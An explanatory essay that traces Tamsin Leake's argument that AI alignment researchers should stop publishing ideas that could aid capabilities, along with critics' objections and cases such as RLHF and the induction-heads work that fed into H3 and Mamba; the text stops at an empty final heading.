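# Tamsin Leake's case against publishing AI alignment ideas that could help capabilities

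## The 2022 post and the word "exfohazard"

Tamsin Leake, who posts as carado, is an AI alignment researcher who has argued that people in the field should stop publishing their ideas about AI, because those ideas may help others build dangerous systems sooner. Leake developed the argument in two posts on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers share their work. The first, *publishing alignment research and exfohazards*, from autumn 2022, describes a personal difficulty and wishes for a tool that would ease it. The second, *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, from 2 May 2024, is addressed to everybody.

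Leake was an independent researcher at the time of the first post and launched Orthogonal, a European non-profit, in 2023. The founding announcement, *Orthogonal*, says the organization works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. It also mentions that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, was funding Leake's research. Leake's LessWrong profile lists Leake as Orthogonal's co-founder and head of research.

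Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Leake uses the term more narrowly, chiefly for building an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human that also wants the right things. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not they are aligned. Leake's worry starts from the fact that the two differ more in aim than in content. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023) illustrates this with the group's own plan, which is to write down a formal goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and to design an AI that accepts a formal goal and acts to achieve it. Someone who only wants a more powerful machine would have little use for the goal alone, but many people would want a working design for an AI that pursues whatever goal its owner gives it.

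### What Leake wrote in 2022

Leake begins with four reasons for publishing posts on a blog and, in some cases, on LessWrong as well. The blog's original purpose was to let Leake link to a post in conversation instead of explaining the same idea again. Writing an idea down more formally also made it clearer. Later posts, by Leake or anyone else, could link to earlier ones and build a web of related ideas. Finally, readers responded in LessWrong's comments or on the chat service Discord.

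But Leake increasingly wanted to write up ideas that seemed risky to publish, mainly because they might advance AI capabilities. Leake judged the risk alone or with advice from trusted peers. The post gives no example of such an idea, since that would mean publishing it, and no test for telling risky ideas from safe ones, so an outsider can't check whether the worry was justified in any particular case.

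Most of the post is about how to share such ideas with trusted readers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on alignment, could safely read everything Leake had written. But it was impractical to send a private link to him and everyone else Leake trusted each time. Leake therefore wished for a platform, or a new LessWrong feature, that would let authors choose which people or groups can open a post, perhaps with a small warning sign beside its title.

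Leake thought that a single "trusted" mark on people's accounts would not be enough. Writing a post meant for the most careful readers should not entitle someone to see everything those readers see. An author might also trust someone with one post but not another. Leake considered letting authors give access to whole organisations, such as MIRI, or treating permission to post on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's more selective sister site, as a rough sign of trustworthiness. Leake conceded that all of this seemed hard to work out, let alone build.

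In the meantime Leake would keep making unlisted posts, web pages that anyone with the link can read but that appear in no index or feed. Leake sent the links only to a very small group of people who could be trusted with hazardous ideas and whom Leake could message out of the blue without awkwardness. The second condition was unrelated to safety and presumably excluded some readers whose opinion Leake wanted. An unlisted post keeps much of the value of a public one, since writing it clears the author's head and the author can send the link to a friend. But it contributes much less to a web of ideas, because a public post that links to it reveals its address.

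In the 2022 post, Leake asks for a way to share more ideas with the right people, but sets no rule for other researchers. Leake does so in the 2024 post, which opens with the claim that "Basically all ideas/insights/research about AI is potentially exfohazardous". There Leake asks others to keep such ideas within private communication, arguing that capabilities researchers are more numerous and have more resources. Leake's own practice also became stricter at some point, and Leake later reported having unlisted some posts over "wide concerns about people being careless about exfohazards".

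### From "infohazard" to "exfohazard"

The 2022 post opens with a one-line correction that Leake meant "exfohazard", not "infohazard", but the body still uses the older word. The reason for the correction starts with the term "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This very broad definition leaves open who suffers the harm, how large it is, and whether some greater benefit outweighs it.

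Bostrom sorted these hazards into many types, and a 2020 explainer by the research group Convergence Analysis covered several of them. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to facts that are already public, which can help an adversary find the promising options among countless ways of doing harm. A spoiler hazard, which is milder, comes from a truth that ruins a pleasure that depended on suspense. If the worry about Leake's unpublished posts was right, they would be idea hazards.

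Yudkowsky wanted to split this family up. In a LessWrong post against using "infohazard" for collectively destructive information (dated 15 July 2022 on LessWrong's index page *Information Hazards*), he proposed keeping the word for information that a person would rather not hear. His standard example is a spoiler for a book the person is still reading. Reddit users hide the ending behind a spoiler tag to protect the reader, whereas most secrecy protects the person keeping the secret.

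For the other kind, he imagined a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing the recipe would not hurt the person who knew it, and might benefit them, since they could conquer somewhere or sell the recipe to someone who would. But society as a whole would prefer nobody knowing it to everybody knowing it. His more realistic example was the DNA sequence of smallpox. Reading it would not affect his mind, but he would rather it were not available to people willing to make some effort. (One commenter replied that, on learning the sequence was available, they had been unable to resist saving a copy to a text file, an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.) Yudkowsky complained that "infohazard" had picked up strange and mystical connotations from its use for information that harms the knower, and that these were now attached to a much more mundane sort of danger.

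An exfohazard is information that may benefit the person who learns it but harms society if many people know it. Yudkowsky had first published a longer version of the argument on Facebook, where he thought the best suggestions for a name were "malinfo" and "sociohazard", and he preferred the second. The user shminux then proposed "outfohazard", a pun on the "in" of "info", which Yudkowsky liked better. In a last edit, he reported that his mind kept turning it into "exfohazard", so that was evidently what the word should be.

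Leake's correction follows Yudkowsky's usage. The original wording was correct by Bostrom's definition, under which both spoilers and ideas that speed up the arrival of a dangerous AI are information hazards.

### Objections to the word

Several commenters thought this was exactly the reason to leave "infohazard" alone. They argued that Bostrom's paper had fixed the meaning in 2011 and that people in biodefence and elsewhere were using it. The user Buck added that the collectively destructive kind is more important and comes up more often, so it should keep the familiar word, and the rarer kind could have a new one such as "cognitohazard". Yudkowsky was in effect proposing to adopt the narrow reading, on which an infohazard harms only the person who knows it. Convergence Analysis had already described that reading as a misunderstanding of the term.

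The best reply came from commenters who knew the word "infohazard" from fiction. In web novels and on the SCP Foundation wiki, a site of collaborative horror stories, an infohazard is something that hurts whoever learns it. One of them thought that it would be hard to get scholars to adopt a new term, and harder to get novelists to. That seems right, so a newcomer who reads that an AI paper is "infohazardous" may well picture a text that harms its readers. Conjecture, an AI company that needed the term for practical purposes, published its internal infohazard policy two weeks after Yudkowsky's post and noted there that the term was underspecified and that people had used it in more than one sense.

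The evidence that the new word caught on is mixed. Almost six months later, one commenter still mostly heard "infohazard" used in its original sense, and another had never come across "exfohazard". But some people on LessWrong did use it, and the site's index page lists titles containing the word from December 2022, December 2023 and February 2025.

A more serious objection is that any short word for dangerous information lets people call for secrecy without defending their reasons. The user localdeity pointed out that "infohazard" sounds like information that everybody should want suppressed, while Bostrom's definition also covers information that one particular speaker wants suppressed. A commenter in the same discussion gave the example of someone in a church who calls it an infohazard for the congregation to learn that their priest molested children twenty years ago. The speaker's bold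 claim is that the matter should stay quiet because many churchgoers would be heartbroken and lose their faith. If anybody protests, the speaker retreats to the modest claim that the news would distress people and one should think carefully before releasing it, then returns to the bold claim once the objectors have left. The commenter was also uneasy that a community should want a short word for this at all, since languages tend to give short words to things that people mention often. The proposed remedy was to treat the bare term with suspicion and require whoever uses it to state the reasons for secrecy up front.

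Others doubted that the word itself was harmful. One replied that the church official could use any expression equally well if everyone took it to mean "information whose spread harms the community", and that telling opponents their vocabulary suggests corruption is a weak answer to their argument. Another attributed the short form to bloggers' habit of shortening every phrase they use a lot. The critic granted that people made excuses of this kind long before the word existed, and claimed only that the word makes such excuses easier to make.

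Yudkowsky's distinction helps here more than either side noticed. The covered-up information most easily fits his narrow sense of an infohazard, since most people would be upset to learn such a thing about their priest. It isn't an exfohazard, because parents who find out can protect their children, and the children are safer if the whole congregation knows. The disclosure harms the priest and whoever shielded him, and Yudkowsky had pointed out that English already has a word, "secret", for information that benefits the hearer at the expense of the person keeping it. So a person who calls something an exfohazard is making a claim about society at large, and others can ask for the reasons behind it.

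Another comment on Yudkowsky's post raised the issue of hypocrisy, arguing that anyone who sincerely considers a piece of information exfohazardous ought to avoid learning it too, or they may be passing off a private monopoly as concern for the public. This objection has some force against a person who collects other people's dangerous ideas, but less against Leake in 2022, who had already thought of the ideas and could hardly forget them. In the exchange *some important insights about how to solve alignment will be dual use*, one participant suggested calling exfohazards "trade secrets" when talking to people who find the concept preposterous. Another had given up on reaching such people and felt that it would amount to manipulating them. "Trade secret" is a more familiar term, but it means information that a firm keeps for its own advantage, which is the motive the critics suspected.

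### A test case

An invented, harmless example can help test how much the definition settles. Many people who train neural networks start with very small adjustments and increase them over the first few thousand steps, because training otherwise tends to become unstable. In the example, a researcher works out why this helps, and the explanation lets anyone calculate how long the slow start should last.

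The explanation easily meets the first half of the definition, because whoever learns it wastes fewer training runs. It meets the second half only if cheaper training brings powerful AI closer by a worrying amount, that AI would probably be unaligned, and alignment researchers, who also want to know what training does to a model, would not gain enough from the explanation to make up for the harm. Nobody needs to argue the second half for the household bomb, but here it is the entire dispute, so two people who agree on what "exfohazard" means can disagree about whether this finding is one.

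The phrase about many people knowing also fits the case badly, because the effect depends on which people learn the explanation. One well-equipped laboratory might change far more with it than ten thousand hobbyists would. This is presumably why Leake wanted to choose readers by name and not simply to have fewer of them.

Convergence Analysis's explainer used "information hazard" for information that there is a specific reason to think could cause harm, and "potential information hazard" for information whose possible risk someone merely thinks is worth bearing in mind. It warned against applying the stronger label to, for instance, all of biological research. One reader had wondered whether all basic research would qualify, which would leave the concept with little meaning. The training result slightly exceeds the standard for the weaker label, since one can at least describe how it might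 do harm. In 2024 Leake applied the weaker label, "potentially exfohazardous", to nearly everything about AI and used it to justify a strong request.

A commenter on the 2022 post defined an exfohazard more briefly as "information that should not be leaked". People often use the word this way, but under this definition, calling the training result an exfohazard just means that it should be kept private, so it can't also be a reason for keeping it private. The reason has to come from an estimate of how much publishing the result would speed up alignment compared with capabilities.

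## Does publishing help capabilities more than alignment?

In the 2024 post, Leake made an estimate of this kind for AI research as a whole, though without numbers. Leake did not set the argument out formally, but it rests on five premises:

1. Somebody has to solve alignment before anybody builds an unaligned superintelligence.
2. Alignment is harder than building just any superintelligence, and more of the work has to happen in sequence, one step after another.
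3. Capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers and have far more resources.
4. Almost no finding helps alignment alone, because a design for an aligned AI is only a few changes away from a design for an unaligned one.
5. Alignment researchers need other people's ideas less than capabilities researchers do.

Leake concluded that publishing usually helps capabilities more than alignment, and wanted researchers to ask of each piece of work, "does this help alignment more than capabilities?" Because the aim is to solve alignment before capabilities research produces dangerous AI, a finding that saves alignment researchers a month is bad to publish if it saves capabilities researchers a year. Several critics agreed that this was the right question but disagreed with Leake's answer.

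It is less clear whether alignment being hard, and having fewer researchers than capabilities, favors silence. If alignment requires a long sequence of steps, any delay to capabilities is valuable, because extra researchers can't make up for lost years. But not publishing also slows alignment, because researchers have to repeat finished steps they can't read about. In a larger capabilities field, a publication reaches more people who would use it to build powerful AI, but the field already has so many ideas that one more may hardly change its speed.

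### Helpful systems and aligned systems

Many of Leake's critics agreed that findings rarely help only alignment, but a finding that also helps capabilities can still help alignment more. Leake also argued that people tend to make mistakes when they carry out a plan, and that no alignment plan fails harmlessly. This is a serious worry about a nearly finished design, such as the one Orthogonal hopes to produce, but less of a worry about a paper on, say, how a language model stores facts.

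Leake was especially worried about publishing work that makes AI understandable or helpful, because a helpful AI will help anyone, and more people are trying to build any superintelligence at all than an aligned one. One commenter was puzzled by this, because the fear had always been that nobody knew how to make an AI truly helpful, and Leake now seemed to be saying that it might be possible but would be bad if the wrong people used it.

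The user habryka thought the commenter had made good points but defended Leake's distinction. A system can do what its user wants in the short term without having goals that would stay safe if it became very powerful, and habryka did not expect success at the first to carry over well to the second. Many people want to build general AI without making it safe, so a tool that helps developers build whatever they like will mostly help them do that sooner. Helpful AI also makes money, which attracts investment, and investors do not have to pay for the risk of extinction. On this account, research can speed up capabilities even if it contains no ideas about how to make a model more capable.

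LawrenceC, who wrote the longest reply, thought that Leake must believe something stronger: that almost none of what people call alignment research helps alignment. LawrenceC guessed that this was their largest disagreement, and would have agreed that people should stop publishing if it were true. But they should then stop doing the research too, and Leake would need to argue for the claim directly. This seems right to critics and supporters alike, because someone who thinks interpretability (research into what happens inside a trained model) contributes nothing to alignment will conclude that every interpretability paper helps capabilities more than alignment, however small its effect on capabilities.

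### What an untested idea is worth

The user leogao was sympathetic to caution but thought that Leake greatly underestimated how hard it is to help capabilities. leogao argued that most machine learning papers make no real progress. Researchers have their own plans for reaching general AI and are busy trying to convince everybody else of them, so they ignore an outsider's idea unless it comes with strong experimental evidence or the endorsement of someone they respect. In leogao's view, they lack knowledge of which ideas are correct. leogao made an exception for alignment researchers who work directly on capabilities, and thought they should not be doing that work.

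A commenter who agreed gave examples from the history of deep learning. Some popular training techniques worked, but arguably not for the reasons their inventors gave. Much clever work on Bayesian neural networks, which estimate how uncertain their predictions are, turned out to be of little use. Newcomers hear mostly about the successes, with explanations that people often made up afterwards, and so overestimate how much insight drove progress. The commenter would reconsider publishing a better way to initialise a network or use its processors if small or medium-sized experiments had confirmed it. The hypothetical explanation of why networks train better after a slow start would qualify once its discoverer had tested it.

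LawrenceC made the related point that Leake's picture of research includes clever people and the ideas they read but leaves out experiments, which are the bulk of capabilities work and a substantial part of alignment work. If most of the effort goes into testing whether an idea is true, then someone who has established a useful capabilities result has usually been doing capabilities research. Most of Leake's readers already agreed that such results should stay private.

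These objections justify publishing a speculative blog post much better than they justify publishing a careful paper. Leake's request covered "ideas/insights/research" without distinguishing between them, and leogao's argument becomes less reassuring the more thoroughly a researcher has tested something.

Leake's claim that alignment researchers need outside ideas less is the weakest of the five. It depends on alignment researchers being more rational, and on rational people being able to work out more for themselves. Leake gave no evidence for this, and LawrenceC suspected the reverse. A capabilities researcher can change a model, train it and see whether its prediction error goes down. Someone with a theory of how a model might come to deceive its makers has no such measure and can go wrong for a long time without noticing, so they need other people to check their reasoning. If alignment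 researchers really are more able, their published ideas are also more likely to be useful to capabilities researchers, which supports Leake's conclusion for a different reason.

### Putting numbers on it

Another critic doubted that safety researchers had unusually good ideas compared with researchers at the top laboratories. Leake answered that their ideas only had to be reasonably good. A commenter then supposed that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by ten to one and that both groups are equally able. In that case, capabilities would advance at most 10% faster even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time. The commenter also supposed that safety research would go half as fast if safety researchers stopped publishing. On these assumptions, not publishing would slow safety research far more than it could slow capabilities.

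For example, suppose that without publishing, solving alignment would take 20 years and building an unaligned superintelligence would take 10. If publishing doubled the speed of alignment research, alignment would take 10 years. If it also made capabilities research 10% faster, the unaligned superintelligence would take 10/1.1, or about 9.1 years. The unaligned system would still come first, but by about 11 months instead of ten years, and the order could reverse if something else, such as regulation, delayed it modestly.

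If publishing multiplies the speed of alignment by *a* and the speed of capabilities by *c*, it improves alignment's relative position when *a* is greater than *c*. If both speeds doubled, both would take half as long, and whichever was going to come first still would. So in the commenter's example, publishing stops helping only if it doubles the speed of capabilities, an increase ten times the assumed maximum.

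The result depends heavily on how much silence slows alignment. If silence slows it by a fraction *s*, then *a* is 1/(1 − *s*). With *s* at 5%, publishing makes alignment only about 5.3% faster, so if it speeds up capabilities by more than that, it helps capabilities more.

| | Alignment | Unaligned superintelligence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 20 years | 10 years | 2.00 |
| Publishing, if silence halves alignment's speed | 10 years | 9.1 years | 1.10 |
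| Publishing, if silence costs alignment 5% | 19 years | 9.1 years | 2.09 |

In the last row, publishing leaves alignment slightly worse off than silence would. But the commenter allowed 10% for people trying to advance capabilities, and accidental help from people trying to do something else should be much smaller. If it were 1%, publishing would be better for alignment as long as silence set alignment back by more than about 1%. Leake would therefore need to show either that silence does alignment very little harm or that there is some reason why alignment research helps capabilities out of proportion to the number of people doing it. Someone in the thread immediately suggested RLHF as such a reason.

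### The dispute over RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as a first step towards aligning more powerful systems, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), published two months after ChatGPT's release, defends the decision to work on RLHF.

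Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway by the time they needed it. More generally, he expected safety research to account for a small part of progress in capabilities, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed up progress. In a footnote added later, he guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

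A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter estimated that the effect was about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying models had also improved considerably, that ChatGPT was much easier for the public to use, and that people had not realised how good language models already were. Their estimates moved closer as they clarified what they were counting. One estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have caused a delay of one to four weeks, and the other thought that the extra investment had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks.

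Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, soon provided a rough test. It behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable, and the writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft built it without RLHF. But another commenter blamed poor training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but even the low estimates are large for a small group of researchers.

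To answer Leake's question, we would also need to know how much sooner RLHF will let anyone solve alignment, and nobody in the exchange tried to estimate that. Christiano argued that more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical ingredients, and that researchers learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it. I don't know how to convert these benefits into weeks, and most of them disappear if the approach cannot work for very powerful systems, as some of his critics believe.

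The case is also weaker evidence about publishing than it first appears. OpenAI both did the research and made the product, so keeping the papers private would not have prevented ChatGPT. The critic noted that in the year and a half after GPT-3, the only other capabilities lab to set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano's team had published its first results in 2017, but other companies mostly didn't use them until a successful product showed their value, much as leogao would have predicted.

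### From induction heads to new architectures

Interpretability offers a clearer case, because strangers read a safety paper and used it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied how language models learn from the text in their prompts. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, presented the study as a contribution to safety, since people who understand a model's internal workings may be able to anticipate its failures.

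An induction head is a small mechanism that continues a pattern. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" a more likely continuation because "sat" followed the earlier "cat". It relies on an earlier component that marks each word, or token, with the one before it. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models during training and found that induction heads form at the same point as the models suddenly get better at learning from context. When they disabled the heads in small models, much of this ability disappeared. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes the mechanism in large models as more complex, though based on the same principle.

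Nine months later, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this work to design a new kind of language model. Nearly all language models are Transformers, which compare each token with every earlier one, so long texts take a lot of computation. State space models need less computation because they carry forward a fixed-size summary, but they were worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested them on two artificial tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that variants of these tasks account for most of what Transformers learn from context. In the first task, named after the induction head, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker. A Transformer's attention mechanism scored 100%, while the two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%.

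Fu and colleagues concluded that existing state space models could not remember a token after a particular event or compare tokens across a text. They built a layer called H3 to do both, and it also scored 100%. On a standard collection of web pages, H3 had a perplexity of 21.0 (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better), compared with 24.0 for the best earlier state space model and 20.6 for a Transformer.

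So the finding did contribute to capabilities research, which rules out the "zero" in LawrenceC's estimate that alignment work has produced "very few (if not zero)" capabilities insights. The size of the contribution is harder to judge. The best model in the paper combined H3 with two attention layers and reached 19.6, ahead of the Transformer. But the same combination with an older state space layer that had failed the induction task did almost as well, at 19.8, so most of the gain evidently came from mixing two kinds of layer. Fu and colleagues also credited their second task, which tests the recall of paired items, to a different paper, so they might have found the same weakness without Olsson and colleagues' work.

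The safety research nevertheless continued to influence model design. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) combined H3's design with a mechanism that lets a state space model keep some information and discard the rest. They wrote that they had built on intuition from two artificial tasks, one of them induction heads. Their three-billion-parameter model matched Transformers twice its size. Researchers who design such architectures still use related recall tests. *MDN* (2026) describes one of these tests as highly predictive of language performance, and *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) uses the same test to compare several designs. Both credit the test to a 2023 paper by Arora and colleagues, so the link to the original safety research is now indirect.

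One LessWrong user cited the H3 paper as an example of interpretability improving capabilities, and knew of no paper in which it had improved safety. Another replied that if alignment is hard, nobody will solve it without understanding how training shapes what a model does internally, so researchers should ask whether they are gaining the most relevant understanding for their time. The first user agreed, but thought that most interpretability researchers studied whatever looked easy and interesting. I think this is the best argument for Leake's position on interpretability, though comparing capability and safety gains this way is not quite fair. An architecture researcher can report a three-point improvement in perplexity within a year. If work on induction heads ever contributes to a better understanding of deception, that would take longer to appear, and there is no standard score for it.

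### When agents run the experiments

The argument that untested ideas are worth little assumes that testing them is slow and expensive, but this has begun to change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much AI agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs.

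These figures measure one company's productivity, and any implications for publishing are an inference. If a laboratory can give an agent a speculative post and get back a small experiment by the evening, it becomes easier to find out which ideas are correct, so the ideas themselves become more useful. An author's lack of reputation is also less likely to keep an idea from being noticed, since an agent can read everything, including posts that no busy researcher would open. Alignment researchers can use agents too, but they may gain less for the reason LawrenceC gave: an agent can easily check whether a change lowers a model's prediction error, but there is no equally simple way to check a theory of deception.

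I would not give this too much weight yet. The agents failed at 75% of the harder coding tasks involved in running models for users, and some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day, so nobody is likely to test every idea on the internet. Agents that can test ideas can also increasingly propose them, and a lab that already has plenty of ideas has less use for those published by outsiders.

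## What silence costs, and whether small harms count

Leake thought authors should ask whether a publication's overall effect, including any help to capabilities, is good or bad. If it is bad, how bad it is "doesn't matter a whole lot". In Leake's view, the chance of catastrophe depends on many small influences, so declining to add a bad one counts as doing one's part. Leake intended to keep steering capabilities researchers' attention away from useful concepts, even if this made very little difference.

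This rule is correct for choosing between two known outcomes. If publishing a post makes things slightly worse overall and keeping it private doesn't, the author should keep it private. But almost every finding helps both alignment and capabilities, as Leake insists, so an author must estimate the size of both effects to tell whether publishing would make things better or worse overall.

One commenter objected that someone whose limit for harm is zero can't do anything, so Leake would have to name an acceptable amount of capabilities progress before anybody could talk about AI in a group. That is a good objection to banning any help to capabilities, since some listener may find a conversation about alignment useful for capabilities work. But Leake proposed avoiding only net harm. By that standard, a conversation that saves capabilities researchers an hour and alignment researchers a day can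 be acceptable even if the limit is zero.

Neither ban helps a researcher who can't tell whether the net effect is good or bad, and Leake grants that this is hard to know. Suppose an author thinks a post has a 55% chance of improving alignment's position by a day and a 45% chance of worsening it by a day. The expected gain is a tenth of a day, and someone who publishes only what is certainly harmless gives that up. The size of the stakes also determines how much care the decision deserves. If they were a year instead of a day, the same odds would justify weeks of thought and a lot of advice.

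A commenter in a related discussion, who decides case by case which ideas to publish, called this "super annoying and stressful" and never expected to learn whether the decisions were right. The other participant wanted people to stop worrying altogether about speeding up AI, arguing that frightened people treat uncertain harms as likely and uncertain benefits as doubtful. The commenter thought this was a bad plan, since some work speeds up AI a great deal for a tiny safety benefit. That objection seems right, but it depends on the size of the speedup and of the benefit.

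### Ideas that are already public

Leake also argued that an idea already being public doesn't justify spreading it further. In Leake's image, if a ship has "85% sailed", nobody should bring it up to 87%. People don't give every public idea the attention it deserves, so mentioning one can still change what they work on. Labelling it as frightening doesn't help, because readers learn from the label which ideas are powerful.

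The history of RLHF partly supports this, because other companies mostly ignored the technique until ChatGPT succeeded. But it took a hugely successful product to draw their attention, and two percentage points would be a lot for a blog post.

In comments elsewhere, Leake applied the same reasoning to public awareness of AI's power, saying it was probably doing more harm than good ("not sure!"). Leake argued that some people who learn how powerful AI is will want to build it and others will fear it, but one capable builder could be enough to kill everyone, and the frightened people would struggle to stop all the builders. Leake criticized OpenAI mainly for turning its GPT models into a product and setting off a public frenzy, more than for building them. Leake accepted that people would find out eventually, but wanted to delay it. However, a commenter on the 2024 post pointed out that visible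 advances in capabilities had been one of the main things making progress on AI policy possible.

Christiano had made nearly the opposite case in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested whether AI models were becoming dangerous and later became the non-profit METR. He wanted the team to share more of its test tasks, results and observations about language model agents, programs that use a model to pursue a goal step by step. Developers who underestimate a model may guard it too loosely, or wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from the real world. Governments also respond largely to what AI can do. Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from speeding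 up AI.

Christiano and Leake disagree about who would know what if nobody published. Leake expects knowledge of AI's power to stay mostly with people who think hard about it on their own and are therefore more careful. Christiano expects it to stay with the people who build the models, who already have a good sense of what the models can do, while everyone else remains ignorant. Christiano's view is more convincing for test results, but Leake's fits a new technique better, because developers might overlook it too.

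In Christiano's estimate, whether faster AI progress is harmful overall depends on the sizes of its effects. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, because developers would have used up the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now, so the half day gained later would cancel the day lost. But he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days for the later slowdown, and with the same weighting, the net effect ranges from a loss of one present day to a gain of 0.8. This part of his case is also dated, because it assumed that companies were investing little in agents, and OpenAI now uses them throughout its own research. The argument that outsiders need to know what models can do doesn't rely on that assumption.

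### What researchers lose

The first reply to Leake's post called it undignified. The commenter argued that you can't think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that the best people can't do their best thinking under "paranoid secrecy". The commenter had been studying the basics of deep learning and writing posts about them, and believed that both the commenter and the posts' readers now understood the technology slightly better. leogao was more worried about what happens when people become afraid even to think about capabilities, in case they accidentally come up with something dangerous.

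*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023) describes how secrecy goes wrong. Beren had worked at Conjecture and at first agreed with keeping dangerous ideas secret. Typically, someone has an idea that would matter a lot if it were true, and decides that it is too dangerous to pursue. They don't search the literature for it, because that would be tedious and seems pointless, and they don't test it, because that would be capabilities work. As a result, they never learn that the idea is old or doesn't work, and they conclude that dangerous ideas are easy to come by. Beren had often heard people describe an idea as extremely hazardous, only to learn what it was and find that it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results.

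Social incentives make this worse. A person who claims to have a dangerous idea seems both clever and responsible, and nobody can challenge the claim without seeing the idea. Managers can also cite secret reasons to deflect questions or to keep employees from sharing what they know with each other.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, may be a case of a withheld idea. One commenter on Beren's essay, who was not an insider, had heard that people at Conjecture thought of it and treated it as hazardous shortly before other researchers published it. If so, they were right that it was powerful. But according to Christiano, it appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, so one group's silence could hardly have delayed it.

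Staying quiet probably did little harm either. The commenter who decides case by case often keeps quiet about an idea that, if true, others are bound to discover on the way to powerful AI. Once somebody else publishes it, the commenter can discuss it freely, and if it is false, little is lost. This policy is sensible when the idea's author has other work to do, but it is worse when the idea needs criticism to develop, as most ideas seem to. Conjecture's own secrecy policy describes 99% of ideas as "brain food", valuable only because people share them.

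Beren would accept a claim that an idea is hazardous only with strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and that it works on real systems at scale. The idea must also be little known and have no safety implications. A commenter objected to the scale requirement, since an early component of a completely new kind of AI might do nothing impressive until somebody invented the others. The condition about safety implications is also too permissive, because it would let an author publish an idea that helps capabilities enormously if it also helps safety slightly.

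Newcomers would lose more from silence than established researchers. The user esme asked how people could establish themselves as researchers if they never published anything. Alex Altair, an independent researcher hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet (*The perils of AI safety's insularity*). Without public work to judge, employers would have even more reason to hire people they know. Beren argued that Einstein, as a patent clerk, could have discovered nothing if physicists had shared their theories only among professors at a few elite universities.

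An author who stays silent bears the loss of a job or reputation alone, but gets only a minute share of the benefit from the lower risk, because that benefit is spread over everybody alive. This also undermines Leake's remark that the situation "isn't even a prisoner's dilemma", which relies on the point that the silent author benefits too.

### A newcomer who changed their mind

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* (2023) describes this worry from a newcomer's perspective. Prosaic alignment means aligning AI systems built with roughly today's methods, and an s-risk is a risk of suffering on an enormous scale. The author feared that a partly successful alignment method could make extinction less likely but such suffering more likely.

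The post used a model from Christiano to weigh the more ordinary worry about capabilities. In his version, safety researchers are a fraction *A* of all AI researchers, and they speed up capabilities a fraction *B* as much as they would if they were trying to. Speeding up capabilities by a month does *C* times as much harm as speeding up safety by a month does good. The harm divided by the benefit is *A* × *B* × *C*. Christiano guessed 1% or 10% for *A*, 10% for *B* and 10 for *C*, which would make the harm between 1% and 10% of the benefit.

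The post adapted the three factors to a single publication, where they can vary enormously, and admitted that hard numbers were "essentially impossible to conjure". It concluded that sharing the work openly may not be safe if a good outcome depends on something almost unknowable, and it urged authors to think carefully about whom to show it to.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that newcomers wildly overestimate the harm of publishing, which makes them anxious and more likely to leave the field. He added that their early ideas are probably wrong, and that people improve by being wrong repeatedly. Leake answered that the consequences of a mistake could be irreversible. Nanda replied that almost any internet comment has irreversible consequences, and that Leake needed to show that the consequences of a mistake would be large.

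The author later added a note to the post saying they agreed with Nanda and no longer endorsed the argument as strongly. They said they had been too new to judge how hazardous research was, and that their determination never to advance capabilities even slightly had held back their own progress. They still opposed publishing work that blatantly advances capabilities. This is only one person's experience, but this cost is otherwise hard to observe because people who give up rarely write posts about it. By contrast, a commenter who supported Leake in the 2024 discussion urged Nanda by name to consider publishing nothing more, or only useless versions of his work.

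### Scrutiny from outside

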